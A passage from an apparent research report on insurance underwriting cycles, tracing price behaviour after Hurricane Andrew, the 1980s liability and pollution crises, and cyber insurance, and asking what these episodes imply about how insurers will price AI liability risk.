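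The test could also miss a broader kind of learning. After Andrew, some insurers were surprised by how poorly houses in Homestead, Florida, had withstood the wind. If surprises like that led reinsurers to distrust their estimates for every kind of disaster, they would have raised all prices, and the equation would have attributed the increase to lost capital rather than new information. The largest losses also did not have the disproportionate effect that most lost-capital models imply. The equations behind the 19% and 40% figures explained only about 14% of the variation in price changes.

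A Florida hurricane gives reinsurers little apparent reason to think worse of an insurer with no hurricane risk than of one with a lot. Lost capital remains the simplest explanation for the price rises after Hurricane Andrew. Prices started to fall after 1994, even though the Northridge earthquake had struck Los Angeles that January.

### What keeps capital scarce

Stein pointed out that the cost of raising capital cannot explain the shortages alone, because an insurer could avoid having to raise money after a disaster by building up an enormous reserve beforehand. Holding capital must be costly too. Interest on an American insurer's spare capital is taxable in the company and again in its shareholders' hands, which helps explain why many reinsurers set up in Bermuda. Stein guessed, without direct evidence, that distrust of managers matters at least as much as tax. Shareholders may hesitate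 to leave billions of dollars with managers who could use it to grow by selling underpriced policies.

Investors could instead put money into a fund that can pay only for specified losses, which is roughly how a catastrophe bond works. But Stein noted that such a fund gives up the judgement of managers, who are presumably better than scattered investors at pricing complicated risks. That judgement would be especially valuable for a new and poorly understood risk.

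*A Theory of Capital-Driven Cycles in Insurance* (Dicks and Garven, 2018) gives another reason why new capital arrives slowly. In its model, everyone can see that a catastrophe has happened, but each insurer alone knows whether its own customers suffered losses. A badly hit insurer can claim to be healthy, so investors charge even healthy insurers more for capital, in case they are hiding losses. All insurers then sell less cover at higher prices.

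Dicks and Garven assume that the catastrophe reveals nothing about future losses, so new information about the risk plays no part in the price rise. They have not tested their theory on data, but it would apply with some force to AI, because silent cover would make it particularly hard for investors to work out which insurers owed money after a widespread failure.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Evidence from other markets is more mixed. Gron studied four kinds of insurance and found that unexpected falls in capacity were generally followed by higher prices and profits. But Cummins and Danzon argue that her results support the theory for short-tail lines and not for long-tail ones such as general liability, the line the 1980s crisis hit hardest.

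Similarly, Winter's industry-wide data fit the theory before 1980 but not during the 1980s. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu (2013), in *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, explain that plentiful capital should go with low premiums, and so with a high ratio of claims to premiums. In the 1980s the relationship was reversed. Winter suggested that this was partly because his capital figures left out reinsurers. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu treat this as an open question.

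The fit is likely to be poorer in long-tail lines. After a change in liability law, insurers may spend years revising their estimates of what they owe on old policies, and what they learn also informs their estimates for new ones. They then lose capital and gain information at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate in annual industry totals. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu attribute much of the growth in 1980s premiums to higher and more uncertain forecasts of claims.

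Two more recent studies support the lost-capital theory. Eling, Hoyt and Schaper (2020), in *The Impact of Capacity on Price and Productivity Change in Insurance Markets*, found this support in records of individual German insurers from 1954 to 2016, though the effect of capacity on price also depended on interest rates, catastrophes, economic growth and regulation. They say that researchers have not definitively established what causes cycles. Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022), in *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle*, studied quarterly US data from 1970 to 2021 and concluded that shifts in the supply of insurance explain the cycle well.

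Browne and colleagues found that underwriting profits fell with catastrophe losses, but that is partly arithmetic, because claims reduce profits in the quarter when insurers record them. They also found that profits were higher when the industry held more capital, whereas a simple lost-capital theory implies that they should be lower. They interpreted this finding as a sign of market discipline.

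### Doubts about forecasting

Harrington, Niehaus and Yu note that the lost-capital theory cannot readily explain why profits would rise and fall in a predictable cycle, because it relies on unpredictable shocks such as disasters. But profits may not follow a predictable cycle.

Researchers usually look for a cycle by estimating how this year's underwriting result depends on the results of the previous two years:

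result this year = constant + p × last year's result + q × the result two years ago

The equation produces cycles if p² + 4q is below zero, and each cycle then lasts 2π ÷ arccos(p ÷ 2√−q) years. Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, fitted it to US data for 1967 to 2004, allowing for a trend, and got p = 0.94 and q = −0.40, which implies a cycle of 8.6 years. A version that also included the result from three years earlier gave 10.9 years from the same data. The 38 years of data cover only about four such cycles, too few to measure their length with confidence.

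They also asked how often the method would find a cycle if the researcher knew nothing about p and q. If p and q are drawn at random from all the values that keep the results from growing without limit, two-thirds of the pairs produce cycles. Four published studies had found cycles in 80 of the 134 cases they examined, or 60%, which is slightly less than random draws would produce.

Boyer and colleagues tried to predict changes in the ratio of premiums to losses from 1981 onwards, using eight standard methods of extracting a cycle and only the data available at each date. The best method had a typical error of 4.32 points one year ahead, compared with 4.42 for a simple method that ignored cycles. None beat the simple method by a statistically significant margin. Boyer and colleagues concede that such tests are not very powerful, but in their simulations the tests usually detected strong,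 persistent cycles.

Not everyone accepts this. *Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance* reports a hidden cycle of eight to nine years in US loss ratios and finds that models forecast better when they mark the dates of catastrophes. These models do not help predict the catastrophes themselves, but their better forecasts are compatible with the lost-capital theory, since a forecaster who knows that a catastrophe has just happened should expect prices to rise.

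The absence of a regular cycle would matter less to the argument about AI than it seems, because lost capital can still make prices jump after a disaster and then fall. But a forecaster could not conclude from several years of falling AI premiums that prices must soon rise.

### Property insurance since 2000

Property insurance, where disasters are frequent and well recorded, shows how much the response to losses can vary. *Cygenesis* (2026), a report by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, compares price indices with catastrophe losses over 25 years.

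| Period | Commercial property insurance prices | Property-catastrophe reinsurance prices | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | up about 78% | up about 62% | September 11 attacks; Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma |
| 2006 to 2017 | down about 45% | down about 38% | Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami; Hurricanes Sandy, Harvey, Irma and Maria |

Prices fell between 2006 and 2017, even though insurers certainly had new information about disasters. Howden Re attributes this to low inflation and to investors who kept bringing in money, so the industry could absorb the losses, whereas in the early 2000s it had much less capital. A fall in prices after a disaster therefore doesn't prove that the risk was small.

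Prices rose again in the early 2020s, which Howden Re attributes largely to financial conditions. Inflation made claims more expensive. Then rising interest rates reduced the market value of reinsurers' bonds, and their capital shrank sharply in 2022. Hurricane Ian struck that year, but Howden Re describes it as closer to a loss of earnings for reinsurers than a loss of capital.

The bond losses are almost a natural experiment, because they reduced insurers' capital without providing new information about storms or fires. Under the perfect markets model, higher interest rates should make insurance cheaper. In Howden Re's simplified example, an insurer with $100 of premiums, $280 of investments and $80 of capital, paying 35% tax, can earn about 12% on its capital with a combined ratio of 102% or 103% if its investments yield 6%. If they yield 4%, it needs a combined ratio of about 96% or 97%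 to earn the same return, so it must charge about 6% more for the same claims. But when interest rates rose in 2022, premiums rose too.

The episode only partly supports the lost-capital explanation, though. Inflation also pushed prices up, and it was information about future claims. The rise began in 2018, before the bond losses, and Holzheu and Finucane saw no real shortage of capital in 2021. Lost capital probably prolonged the hard market rather than starting it. Howden Re compared charts and did not run a test like Froot and O'Connell's, which could separate the causes.

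In liability insurance for company directors and officers, claims arrive slowly, and insurers were short of information about their losses. Howden Re reports that the combined ratio for this cover averaged about 170% over the five years before prices began to rise, yet prices kept falling for part of that time. In 2020, insurers estimated much smaller losses than eventually emerged.

### What a higher price is evidence of

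The best evidence that lost capital drives prices comes from property reinsurance, where losses are large and insurers learn of them quickly. In long-tail liability, late information and earlier underpricing seem to matter at least as much as lost capital. AI could cause losses like a hurricane's if a failure disabled thousands of firms at once, or losses like those in directors and officers liability if claims over bad advice or biased decisions were disputed for years.

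A jump in premiums after a sudden AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that insurers had worked out the risk. For the thousand firms whose failures share one cause, insurers who believe the failures are independent charge each firm $10,900, but the price that covers the necessary capital is about $109,000. If a loss elsewhere made capital scarce and the price rose to $15,000, the 38% increase would be close to the upper end of what Froot and O'Connell found after a $10 billion catastrophe. Buyers would call it a hard market, but the firms would be paying about a seventh of what the risk costs to insure.

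Prices can also rise further than the risk justifies. In 1993, catastrophe reinsurance sold for five to seven times its usual price, partly because of a shortage that later eased. A customer who judged the risk by that price would have overestimated the risk, and might have thought it had fallen when the price came down.

If AI policies rely on the same reinsurers as property policies, a bad hurricane season or a slump in bond prices could make AI cover more expensive without anyone learning anything about AI. Conversely, an AI loss that was small compared with the industry's capital might barely move prices, even if it exposed a serious weakness.

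Froot and O'Connell's comparison suggests looking at which firms' premiums rise after an AI loss. If premiums rose by the same proportion for a firm that runs its business on AI agents and a firm that hardly uses them, that would point to lost capital. If they rose mostly for firms that rely on the failed system or similar ones, that would point to insurers having learned something about the risk. In that case, the difference in premiums should also persist after new capital arrives and prices generally fall.

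## Liability and pollution insurance before and after the 1980s crisis

General liability insurance pays when a business injures people or damages their property, for example through a faulty product. In the United States, its price barely changed in the early 1980s, then rose sharply in 1985 and 1986 once insurers realised how much they owed on policies they had already sold. The episode is a good test of the forecast that insurers charge properly for a risk only after large losses.

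Pollution insurance is a better test of the rival forecast. Insurers excluded gradual pollution from ordinary policies years before the crisis and sold separate cover for it, roughly as some people expect them to do with AI. But they charged about a third of what that cover would cost them, and by 1986 they had almost stopped selling it.

### Falling margins, 1979 to 1984

Cummins and Danzon show that total US general liability premiums hardly grew in the early 1980s. Harrington and Danzon measured insurers' margins on this insurance by subtracting expenses and the discounted cost of claims from each year's premiums. For the cost of claims, they used insurers' estimates from several years later rather than their initial ones. The margin fell every year from 1979 to 1984 and was negative in 1983 and 1984.

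Insurers did not see all of this at the time. Their first estimates of claim costs also showed margins falling, but they later had to raise those estimates a great deal. Some claims were so slow that at the end of 1989, insurers still had nearly 12% of the estimated cost of accidents in 1980 left to pay.

It is hard to say how clear the warning was. Abraham's *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987) cites figures in which losses on commercial liability policies rose 130% between 1979 and 1984, while gross national product rose about 50%. In Cummins and Danzon's data, losses kept pace with the economy until 1984 and only then began to climb steeply. Abraham's figures deserve some caution because they came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which pools claims data for insurers and was campaigning for higher premiums. But New York City, which pays its own claims, spent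 five times as much on them in 1985 as in 1978.

High interest rates let insurers tolerate low premiums, because investment income could make up for underwriting losses. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (1991) argues that this hid much of the growth in lawsuits over faulty products, and that the first sign of trouble was a shortage of product liability cover in the early 1980s, before prices rose. But Abraham describes commercial liability insurance in those years as widely available at level prices. Both could be right, since product liability is only one part of general liability.

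### The jump in 1985 and 1986

General liability premiums grew by more than 70% a year in 1985 and 1986, so they roughly tripled in two years. Premiums for other kinds of insurance grew by 19% a year, compared with about 5% in the early 1980s. These totals understate the rise in price because coverage also shrank, with higher deductibles, lower limits and more exclusions.

Cummins and Danzon cite a US government survey that directly measured the rates large corporations paid. Between 1985 and 1986 the median rate rose 54% for primary cover, which pays the first part of a claim, and 214% for excess cover, which pays only the part above the primary limit.

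Growth in the size of claims would explain why excess cover rose more. Suppose a firm's primary policy pays the first $1 million of a claim and its excess policy pays the rest. If a typical large claim grows by 50%, from $1.2 million to $1.8 million, the primary insurer still pays $1 million, but the excess insurer's payment quadruples from $200,000 to $800,000.

Some customers could not buy their previous cover at any price. Priest (1987) reports in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* that insurers cut cover for the city of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million. The Canadian city of Mississauga's cover fell from $15 million to $7 million while its premium doubled, so each dollar of cover cost more than four times as much. According to Abraham, nurse-midwives, day-care centres, bars and some obstetricians went without cover for months in some states in 1986 because no insurer would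 sell it. Insurers also pushed businesses towards claims-made policies but met strong resistance.

The losses caused some insurers to fail. About 10 US property and liability insurers failed each year between 1969 and 1983, compared with about 32 a year between 1984 and 1990.

### Old policies and new ones

Cummins and Danzon split the losses that insurers reported each year into the expected cost of policies sold that year and a correction for older policies, whose claims were turning out worse than insurers had assumed. The correction was about 12% of reported losses from 1980 to 1983 and 24% in 1985. The expected cost of new policies grew fastest in 1985 and 1986, when premiums also jumped.

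An insurer can charge for higher expected claims on new policies, but it cannot easily recover losses on policies it has already sold. Suppose an insurer expects each year's policies to cost $100 million in claims, and competition has pushed its price, net of expenses, down to $90 million. After five years it learns that each year's claims will come to $150 million. It owes $250 million more than it thought, and it cannot bill the old customers again. It cannot easily recover the money from new customers either, because a rival with no old policies could undercut it.

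The insurer can, however, charge the right price for new policies. If it normally charges 5% more than expected claims, the new price is $157.5 million, 75% more than before. Higher expected claims alone would raise the price by 50%, and the rest of the increase comes from returning to the usual margin after selling below cost. Despite the increase, the insurer earns only its normal profit on the new policies and is still $250 million short on the old ones.

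The actual rise largely followed this pattern. The markup of premiums over discounted claims dropped sharply between 1982 and 1984, recovered in 1985 and 1986 to slightly above its usual level, and then fell back to about where it had been in the early 1980s. Insurers had mostly returned to normal margins, but they now expected much higher claims.

That estimate was about right. Payments on claims rose steadily through the 1980s, while reserves for future payments lagged and then surged between 1984 and 1986. By 1987 and 1988, payments had caught up with the reserves. So insurers raised prices before paying out most of the money, but after selling years of underpriced policies.

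This supports the forecast that insurers price a risk only after large losses, but no single disaster caused the losses in this case. They came largely from insurers raising their estimates of what they owed, which they could in principle have done sooner.

Neither higher expected claims nor lost capital explains why some customers could not buy cover at all. Cummins and Danzon do not try to explain this with their model, but they suspect that insurers were too uncertain about the law, and knew too little about particular customers, to set a price. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* (1997) also argues that the lost-capital theory explains much about the crisis but not this rationing, which it calls the most prominent feature. It attributes the rationing to lost capital combined with insurers' difficulty in learning the truth about their customers.

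### Tort law and the timing of the crisis

American courts had been making it easier since the 1960s for injured people to sue businesses for compensation under tort law, and the US Justice Department blamed the crisis on this. Logue (1996), in *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, summarises the department's evidence. Product liability filings in federal courts rose 758% between 1974 and 1985, and the average jury award in such cases rose from about $395,000 to $1.85 million.

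Priest, a law professor at Yale, also blames tort law, but he thinks claims grew much too little to explain premiums that rose several times over in a few months. He argues that wider liability broke up the groups of customers among whom insurers spread risk.

Suppose an insurer covers three firms with expected claims of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $30,000. Each firm will pay up to twice its own expected claims, so all three buy. Then courts widen liability, and the expected claims become $20,000, $45,000 and $145,000. The average is now $70,000, so the safest firm leaves. The average for the other two is $95,000, so the middle firm leaves as well. The last firm pays $145,000, or goes uninsured if the insurer stops covering the group.

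Priest regards the higher deductibles, lower limits and new exclusions as attempts to stop this process. They remove the cover that risky firms use most, which makes the policy a better bargain for safer firms. Where these measures failed, insurers withdrew. He adds that injury rates had been falling for years in almost every area, and that the change was in who had to pay. He cites a survey in which a quarter of the 500 largest US companies said they had removed products or services from the market because of liability.

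Winter, who helped develop the lost-capital theory, objected to such explanations because tort law changed over years, while the crisis began quite suddenly in late 1984 after a long period of stable premiums. *The Liability Insurance Market* (Winter, 1991) observes that swings in insurance prices seemed to be growing and had been increasingly concentrated in liability lines since the 1960s. It attributes this to uncertainty and to some parties knowing more than others. On this view, tort law could make liability insurance more prone to crises without determining when they happen. When claims are less predictable, insurers need more capital, and losing capital hurts them more.

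Priest's account implies that cover should return when courts or legislatures narrow liability, while Winter's implies that it should return when insurers have rebuilt their capital. Both things happened at once, which makes it hard to choose between the accounts. By 1987, 42 states had passed some kind of tort reform. New capital also entered the market, some of it through two new insurers, ACE and XL. Executives interviewed for Business Insurance's *Capital from new players helps recovery* credited the new capital, the rebuilt capital of older insurers, and tort reform.

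But the recovery was faster than Priest's theory suggests. Abraham noted in 1987 that nurse-midwives and day-care centres were already finding insurers again, and markups had fallen back by the end of the decade. Priest answered that cover was easier to find only because risky activities had stopped. Schools, for example, had removed their diving boards. That may be true of diving boards, but it poorly explains why midwives and day-care centres could find cover again, since they were still operating.

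Abraham thinks insurers had lost confidence in their ability to predict claims and added a charge for the uncertainty. He estimates that falling interest rates alone could have raised premiums by 50% at most, even where claims took six to eight years to pay. Insurers distrusted courts, which had held some manufacturers liable, for instance, for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about. Abraham admits that he cannot verify this theory without knowing what underwriters were thinking, or say why their confidence collapsed in 1985. A cutback by reinsurers in late 1984 is part of his answer, but that raises the question of why reinsurers lost confidence then.

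Logue suggests that taxes influenced the timing. Congress was debating a reform, passed in 1986, that would cut the top corporate tax rate from 46% to 34% and make insurers discount their reserves when calculating taxable profit. Additions to reserves are deductible, so an insurer that added $100 to its reserve in 1985 saved $46 in tax. If the claim never came, it would pay back only $34 under the new rate. Insurers therefore had a reason to report large losses before the law changed.

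Cummins and Danzon's finding that payments later caught up with reserves suggests that insurers were not simply inventing losses. But taxes could still explain why insurers that had underestimated claims for years admitted it when they did. If so, the date of the crisis depended partly on a tax bill and is a poor guide to when the evidence became convincing.

Some consumer advocates blamed a conspiracy instead. US insurers are largely exempt from antitrust law, and in 1985 ISO told them that the price war was over and that they needed significant increases. Abraham doubts that a cartel could have formed so soon after years of fierce competition, and points out that a cartel would have little reason to refuse to sell at a high price. Logue thinks ISO's encouragement may have made the crisis worse. The executives in Business Insurance recalled that ACE and XL made large profits between 1986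 and 1991, so the first prices high enough to cover losses were probably higher than they needed to be, at least for the kind of cover those two companies sold.

### Pollution cover from 1971 to 1986

Katzman (1987), in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, traces pollution insurance to several large oil spills in the 1960s, which showed insurers that the consequences of an accident could last many years. Ordinary liability policies written after 1971 excluded gradual pollution, such as a tank that leaks for years, but still covered sudden accidents such as explosions.

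By 1973 insurers in London were selling separate policies for the excluded risk. These were claims-made, because decades could pass between a leak, a person's exposure to the chemical and the resulting illness. Under occurrence policies, if a firm had changed insurers during that time, they might have disputed which of them had to pay.

The US government then created demand for this cover. A 1976 law required firms that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste to prove they could pay for damage, including $3 million for each case of gradual pollution and $6 million a year in total. Firms that could not show enough wealth of their own had to buy insurance. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites. Congress also planned to extend the insurance requirement to firms that produced the waste.

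By 1983 at least a dozen insurers were selling gradual pollution cover, and more than 40 had formed a reinsurance pool to share the risk. The exclusion had led insurers to cover the risk explicitly in a new product and charge for it, but the premiums they collected that year were only about a third of the losses they could eventually expect.

The market for pollution insurance collapsed within about three years. London reinsurers pulled out, and by the end of 1984 only about eight insurers in the world still sold pollution cover, mostly to small businesses such as petrol stations and dry cleaners. Only two would insure dangerous sites such as chemical plants. By the summer of 1986 only one insurer offered cover for gradual pollution, and Congress had twice postponed its insurance requirement because firms could not comply.

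Katzman asks why insurers did not just triple their prices, and gives two possible reasons. First, in experiments by the economists Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther, people selling insurance against very unlikely losses demanded far more than the expected loss, while buyers offered less than it. The gap widened as the odds became vaguer. Second, as Priest argues about liability insurance generally, a price based on the average firm drives away the safer ones. Katzman notes that researchers had not yet tested whether either problem mattered much in practice.

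He considers the law the larger obstacle. Under joint and several liability, a court can make any responsible company pay for all the damage. Suppose ten companies dumped waste at a site that costs $50 million to clean up, and nine have since gone bankrupt. The tenth may owe the full $50 million even if it was the most careful of them. Its insurer could have inspected its plant every year and learned nothing about the other nine.

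Courts also interpreted old policies more broadly than insurers had expected. The 1970s exclusion still allowed claims for "sudden and accidental" pollution, and some judges decided that a slow leak was sudden if the company had not known about it. In theory, such a company could claim the full limit of each successive year's policy. Other courts made insurers pay to clean up the customer's own land, although liability insurance exists to pay for harm to others. One estimate put the cost of cleaning up US waste sites at $100 billion to $200 billion, while American property and liability insurers had $48 billion of capital.

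In January 1986, ISO extended the pollution exclusion in its standard policy to sudden pollution. Katzman thought the new wording would at least end arguments about what counted as sudden, because all pollution would now fall under separate policies. However, hardly any insurers sold such policies.

Industry supplied some of the missing cover. Hazardous waste companies formed their own mutual insurer, and 16 chemical companies set up another for excess liability. Katzman expected these companies to price the risk better than ordinary insurers because they understood their own plants. Underwriters had told researchers that they knew little about technologies for reducing chemical risks and had little interest in learning.

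A specialist market for pollution insurance eventually returned. Standard liability policies still exclude most pollution, so firms that want this cover buy it separately. More recently, insurers have begun adding exclusions for PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals that break down extremely slowly.

### How long each step took

| | General liability | Gradual pollution |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence of trouble | Margins falling from 1979 | Large oil spills in the 1960s |
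| First exclusions | Around 1985 | Policies written after 1971 |
| First separate cover | Not applicable | By 1973 |
| First adequate price | 1985 or 1986 | None by the summer of 1986 |
| Evidence to exclusion | About 6 years | At least 2 years |
| Evidence to adequate price | 6 or 7 years | At least 17 years |

The starting dates are rough. Harrington and Danzon could date the fall in general liability margins to 1979 because they had a decade of later claims data. If the count starts in 1983, the first year of negative margins, insurers took only two or three years to correct the price.

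The pollution column gives more reason to doubt that insurers will price AI risk early. Insurers recognised the pollution risk, excluded it from ordinary policies and sold separate cover, all within a few years. They then went at least another 13 years without charging an adequate price. The existence of a new AI policy is therefore weak evidence that its premium is high enough, particularly while there have been few claims.

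### How far AI liability resembles these lines

AI liability, like both of these lines, can fall on policies that insurers have already sold. Most of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, and adding an exclusion to new policies does not remove it from occurrence policies sold in earlier years. If the thousand firms in the earlier example had each bought a $1 million occurrence policy every year for five years, and a court found them all liable throughout for how they used an AI system, insurers could owe up to $5 billion without having charged anything for the risk.

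Such a ruling would be a shared cause of losses, just as a faulty software update would be. In the 1980s, courts changed the rules, and policies sold to unrelated firms became more expensive together. An insurer that spread its AI business across many industries and software suppliers would still be exposed to such a ruling.

The pollution cases also show that exclusions can fail in court. Insurers thought "sudden" had a plain meaning, but some judges disagreed. An AI exclusion has to define AI, and much ordinary software now includes AI. A narrow definition would leave some AI claims outside the exclusion, and a judge might limit a very broad one.

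An AI failure can also involve several companies, such as one that trained the model, another that adapted it and a third that used it on customers. If courts let an injured person collect full damages from whichever company can pay, an insurer would have to worry about firms it has never inspected, as the insurers of waste companies did. The insurer might find it easier to examine the AI developer than pollution insurers found it to trace forgotten dumpers, since the developer is usually a large company that is still in business.

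If Trout and colleagues are right that a hidden AI defect has less time to do damage than a toxic chemical, the delay of 17 years or more is probably too long an estimate for AI cover. The general liability delay is a better comparison for AI claims that lead to long lawsuits.

Firms' short histories with AI should also make AI policies easier to price. Katzman writes that the premium for a claims-made pollution policy depended mainly on what a firm had dumped years earlier, so a careful old company could pay more than a careless new one with a clean record. Most firms have used AI agents for only a few years, so a claims-made AI premium can depend largely on what the firm is doing now, and being careful can lower it.

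AI so far has no counterpart to Superfund, which made firms pay for waste they had disposed of long before the law existed. In the early 1980s, high interest rates let insurers cut prices, and the price war became harder to sustain when rates fell. Today's soft market comes mostly from surplus capital instead, which could last until large losses use it up.

Pollution insurers had customers who were required by law to show that they could pay for damage. Most firms that use AI can choose to go without cover, and many probably would if insurers charged the full price. A collapse of AI cover might therefore attract much less notice than the collapse of pollution cover, which forced Congress to postpone that requirement.

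## Cyber insurance from the ransomware losses to four years of falling prices

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent for AI cover. Like AI today, hacking and computer failure first became a problem for insurers through policies that did not mention them. Insurers had to choose between excluding the risk and selling separate cover for it. Since then, cyber insurers have been through a sharp hard market and about four years of falling prices.

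### Cyber losses on ordinary policies

Many property policies are "all risks" policies, which pay for any damage they do not exclude. A manufacturer could therefore claim on one after a virus wiped the computers that ran its factory. A firm sued by its customers over stolen data could claim on its liability policy. LexBlog (2016) reported that the UK's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, called this exposure "silent" cyber risk.

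The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed insurers' cyber business between October 2015 and June 2016. It was particularly worried about liability, marine, aviation and transport insurance, according to Mondaq's *PRA consultation on cyber risk*. The PRA's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* defined the risk to include accidents, such as lost data, as well as deliberate attacks, so an insurer could owe money even if no hacker was involved.

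In June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as the Russian military hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and US officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, a firm that estimates insured losses, put the insurers' share at more than $3 billion, about 90% of it on policies not written with cyber attacks in mind.

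The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. Although the damage took only hours, silent cover slowed the claim because the two sides first had to argue about what the policy meant.

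### Five years to rewrite the policies

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | The UK regulator finishes its review |
| November 2016 | It writes to insurers and publishes draft expectations |
| June 2017 | NotPetya |
| July 2017 | The regulator publishes its final expectations |
| January 2019 | It tells insurers to do more about silent cover |
| July 2019 | Lloyd's of London announces that every policy must be clear about cyber |
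| January 2020 | The Lloyd's requirement takes effect for property policies |
| By 2021 | It takes effect for liability policies and reinsurance |

The regulator surveyed insurers in May 2018, and *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019) reported the results to their chief executives. Insurers had done some work but needed to do more, especially on silent cover. *PRA sets out plans for regulating 'silent cyber' in 2019* (Intelligent Insurer, 2019) gives part of the reason. Insurers cited challenging market conditions and pressure from brokers. An insurer that added a cyber exclusion on its own would have offered less cover than rivals whose policies stayed silent on cyber, and brokers could have taken their clients elsewhere.

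Lloyd's, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover under common rules, could make its members move together. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, set January 1, 2020 as the deadline for policies covering customers' own property. Insurers had to either exclude cyber losses or explicitly cover them, according to Reuters' *Lloyd's of London calls for cyber cover clarity in insurance policies* (2019). *An Independence Day present from Lloyd's*, by CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk to insurers, gives the later dates for liability and reinsurance. CyberCube also expected problems where a customer bought part of its cover from Lloyd's and part from other insurers, since the two parts might treat the same attack differently. Insurance Insider reports that new wording took several years to spread through property, marine, liability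 and financial policies, and that the Lloyd's bulletin sped up the process.

This history somewhat supports the view that insurers can act before a catastrophe, because the regulator had noticed silent cover a year before NotPetya. But the first binding deadline came two and a half years after the attack, and insurers needed an outside body to impose it. The rule also did not require an adequate price, so an insurer could comply by adding a sentence that confirmed cover and charging nothing for it.

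### Ransomware and the jump in prices

Insurers named and priced the risk in separate cyber policies, but they charged too little. Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Renting ready-made ransomware to other criminals spread rapidly in 2019, and attacks multiplied. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) says the average loss ratio on US cyber insurance rose by 30 points, which made the business unprofitable.

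CyberCube's staff saw claims rise during 2019, but insurers as a group saw the damage only when they published their annual accounts in early 2020. They then raised prices quickly and changed their underwriting rules more slowly. Dyson dates the sharp price rises to 2020 and 2021. In the last quarter of 2021, Marsh's index showed US cyber prices 130% higher than a year earlier.

Insurers also cut the amount of cover they sold. A large company usually buys cyber insurance as a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each pays only after the one below has paid in full. Howden Re found that towers shrank in 2021 and 2022. Insurers tightened their security requirements for customers as well, commonly asking for a second proof of identity at login, backups that attackers could not reach, and software that detects intruders. A firm without these might get no quote.

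Of the theories of why prices jump after losses, new information seems to explain this case better than lost capital. US cyber premiums were about $3 billion in 2019, so a 30-point rise in the loss ratio cost insurers roughly $0.9 billion. That was about a tenth of one percent of the more than $800 billion of capital that US property and liability insurers held. Cyber prices also rose many times faster than commercial insurance prices generally, as one would expect if insurers had learned something about cyber in particular.

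Lost capital may still explain part of the rise, because insurers ration capital between lines of business. A manager who has reported a bad year may get less capital for cyber, and the shrinking towers suggest that this happened. The effect on an individual buyer is the same as if the whole industry had lost money.

The ransomware episode is good evidence that insurers reprice after losses and can do so within about two years. Thousands of separate attacks were enough to cause the repricing without a single catastrophe, although the attacks shared a cause in a broad sense, because the same criminal tools had become easy to rent.

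### Why prices have fallen since

Marsh's global cyber index has fallen in every quarter since the third quarter of 2023. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that cyber rates fell 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States in the last quarter of 2025. Hemenway reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, rates fell 4% worldwide, the thirteenth fall in a row, and were unchanged in the United States after a run of declines.

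These figures compare prices with a year earlier, so thirteen quarterly falls in a row amount to about four yearly cuts. Suppose a policy cost $100,000 before the hard market and its price rose by 130%, to $230,000. Four yearly cuts of 7% would bring it down to about $172,000. Howden Re says prices are still above their 2020 level, and a Marsh broker told Dyson they are above their pre-2019 level.

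Prices fell mainly because insurers prepared for growth that did not come. Howden Re reports that they readied extra capacity in 2023 and 2024, expecting large companies to buy higher limits, small firms to start buying and sales to spread beyond the United States. Forecasts put the market at $17.5 billion to $23.5 billion by the end of 2025, but Munich Re estimates, as cited by Dyson, that insurers collected nearly $15 billion in premiums that year. Insurers used the extra capacity to compete for existing customers. Prices fell more for the largest companies and for customers changing insurer than for small firms and customers renewing with the same one.

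Competition has been fierce in the UK. Average prices there were down 7% in early 2026, but companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion paid 19% less. Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh told Dyson that colleagues considered it "a bit of a bloodbath." She also said that fewer new firms were entering the market.

Some of the decline probably reflects lower risk. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the continued profitability of most insurers' cyber business to better detection of attacks, insurers' security requirements and customers' own spending. Executives told Snape in May 2026 that incidents were more frequent but cost less on average, partly because firms contained them faster. Cyber insurance may have helped make its customers safer, in which case a lower price would be correct.

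Still, cutting prices reduces insurers' margin for error even if claims do not change. An insurer with a loss ratio of 50% that cuts prices by 7% a year for three years ends up with a loss ratio of about 62%. Insurers are also covering more for the money. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson that cover was "broader than ever."

Some of the new cover adds accumulation risk. In 2025 a cyber attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, and many of its small suppliers could not sell to it. Insurers responded by designing policies that pay suppliers when this happens. One attack on a manufacturer could now produce hundreds of claims from firms that were not attacked themselves. S&P Global Ratings says cover for the failure of any outside supplier also adds accumulation risk.

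Prices kept falling after the attack, and Dyson says one reason is that some of the prominent victims of 2025 had little or no insurance. If insurers learned mainly from events themselves, a month without production at a large carmaker should have taught them as much whether or not it was insured. The continued fall in prices suggests that they pay far more attention to claims they have to settle, though they may already have expected attacks of this size.

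Firms may suffer large AI losses that their policies don't cover, especially if exclusions spread. Those losses would do little to correct the price of the cover insurers still sell.

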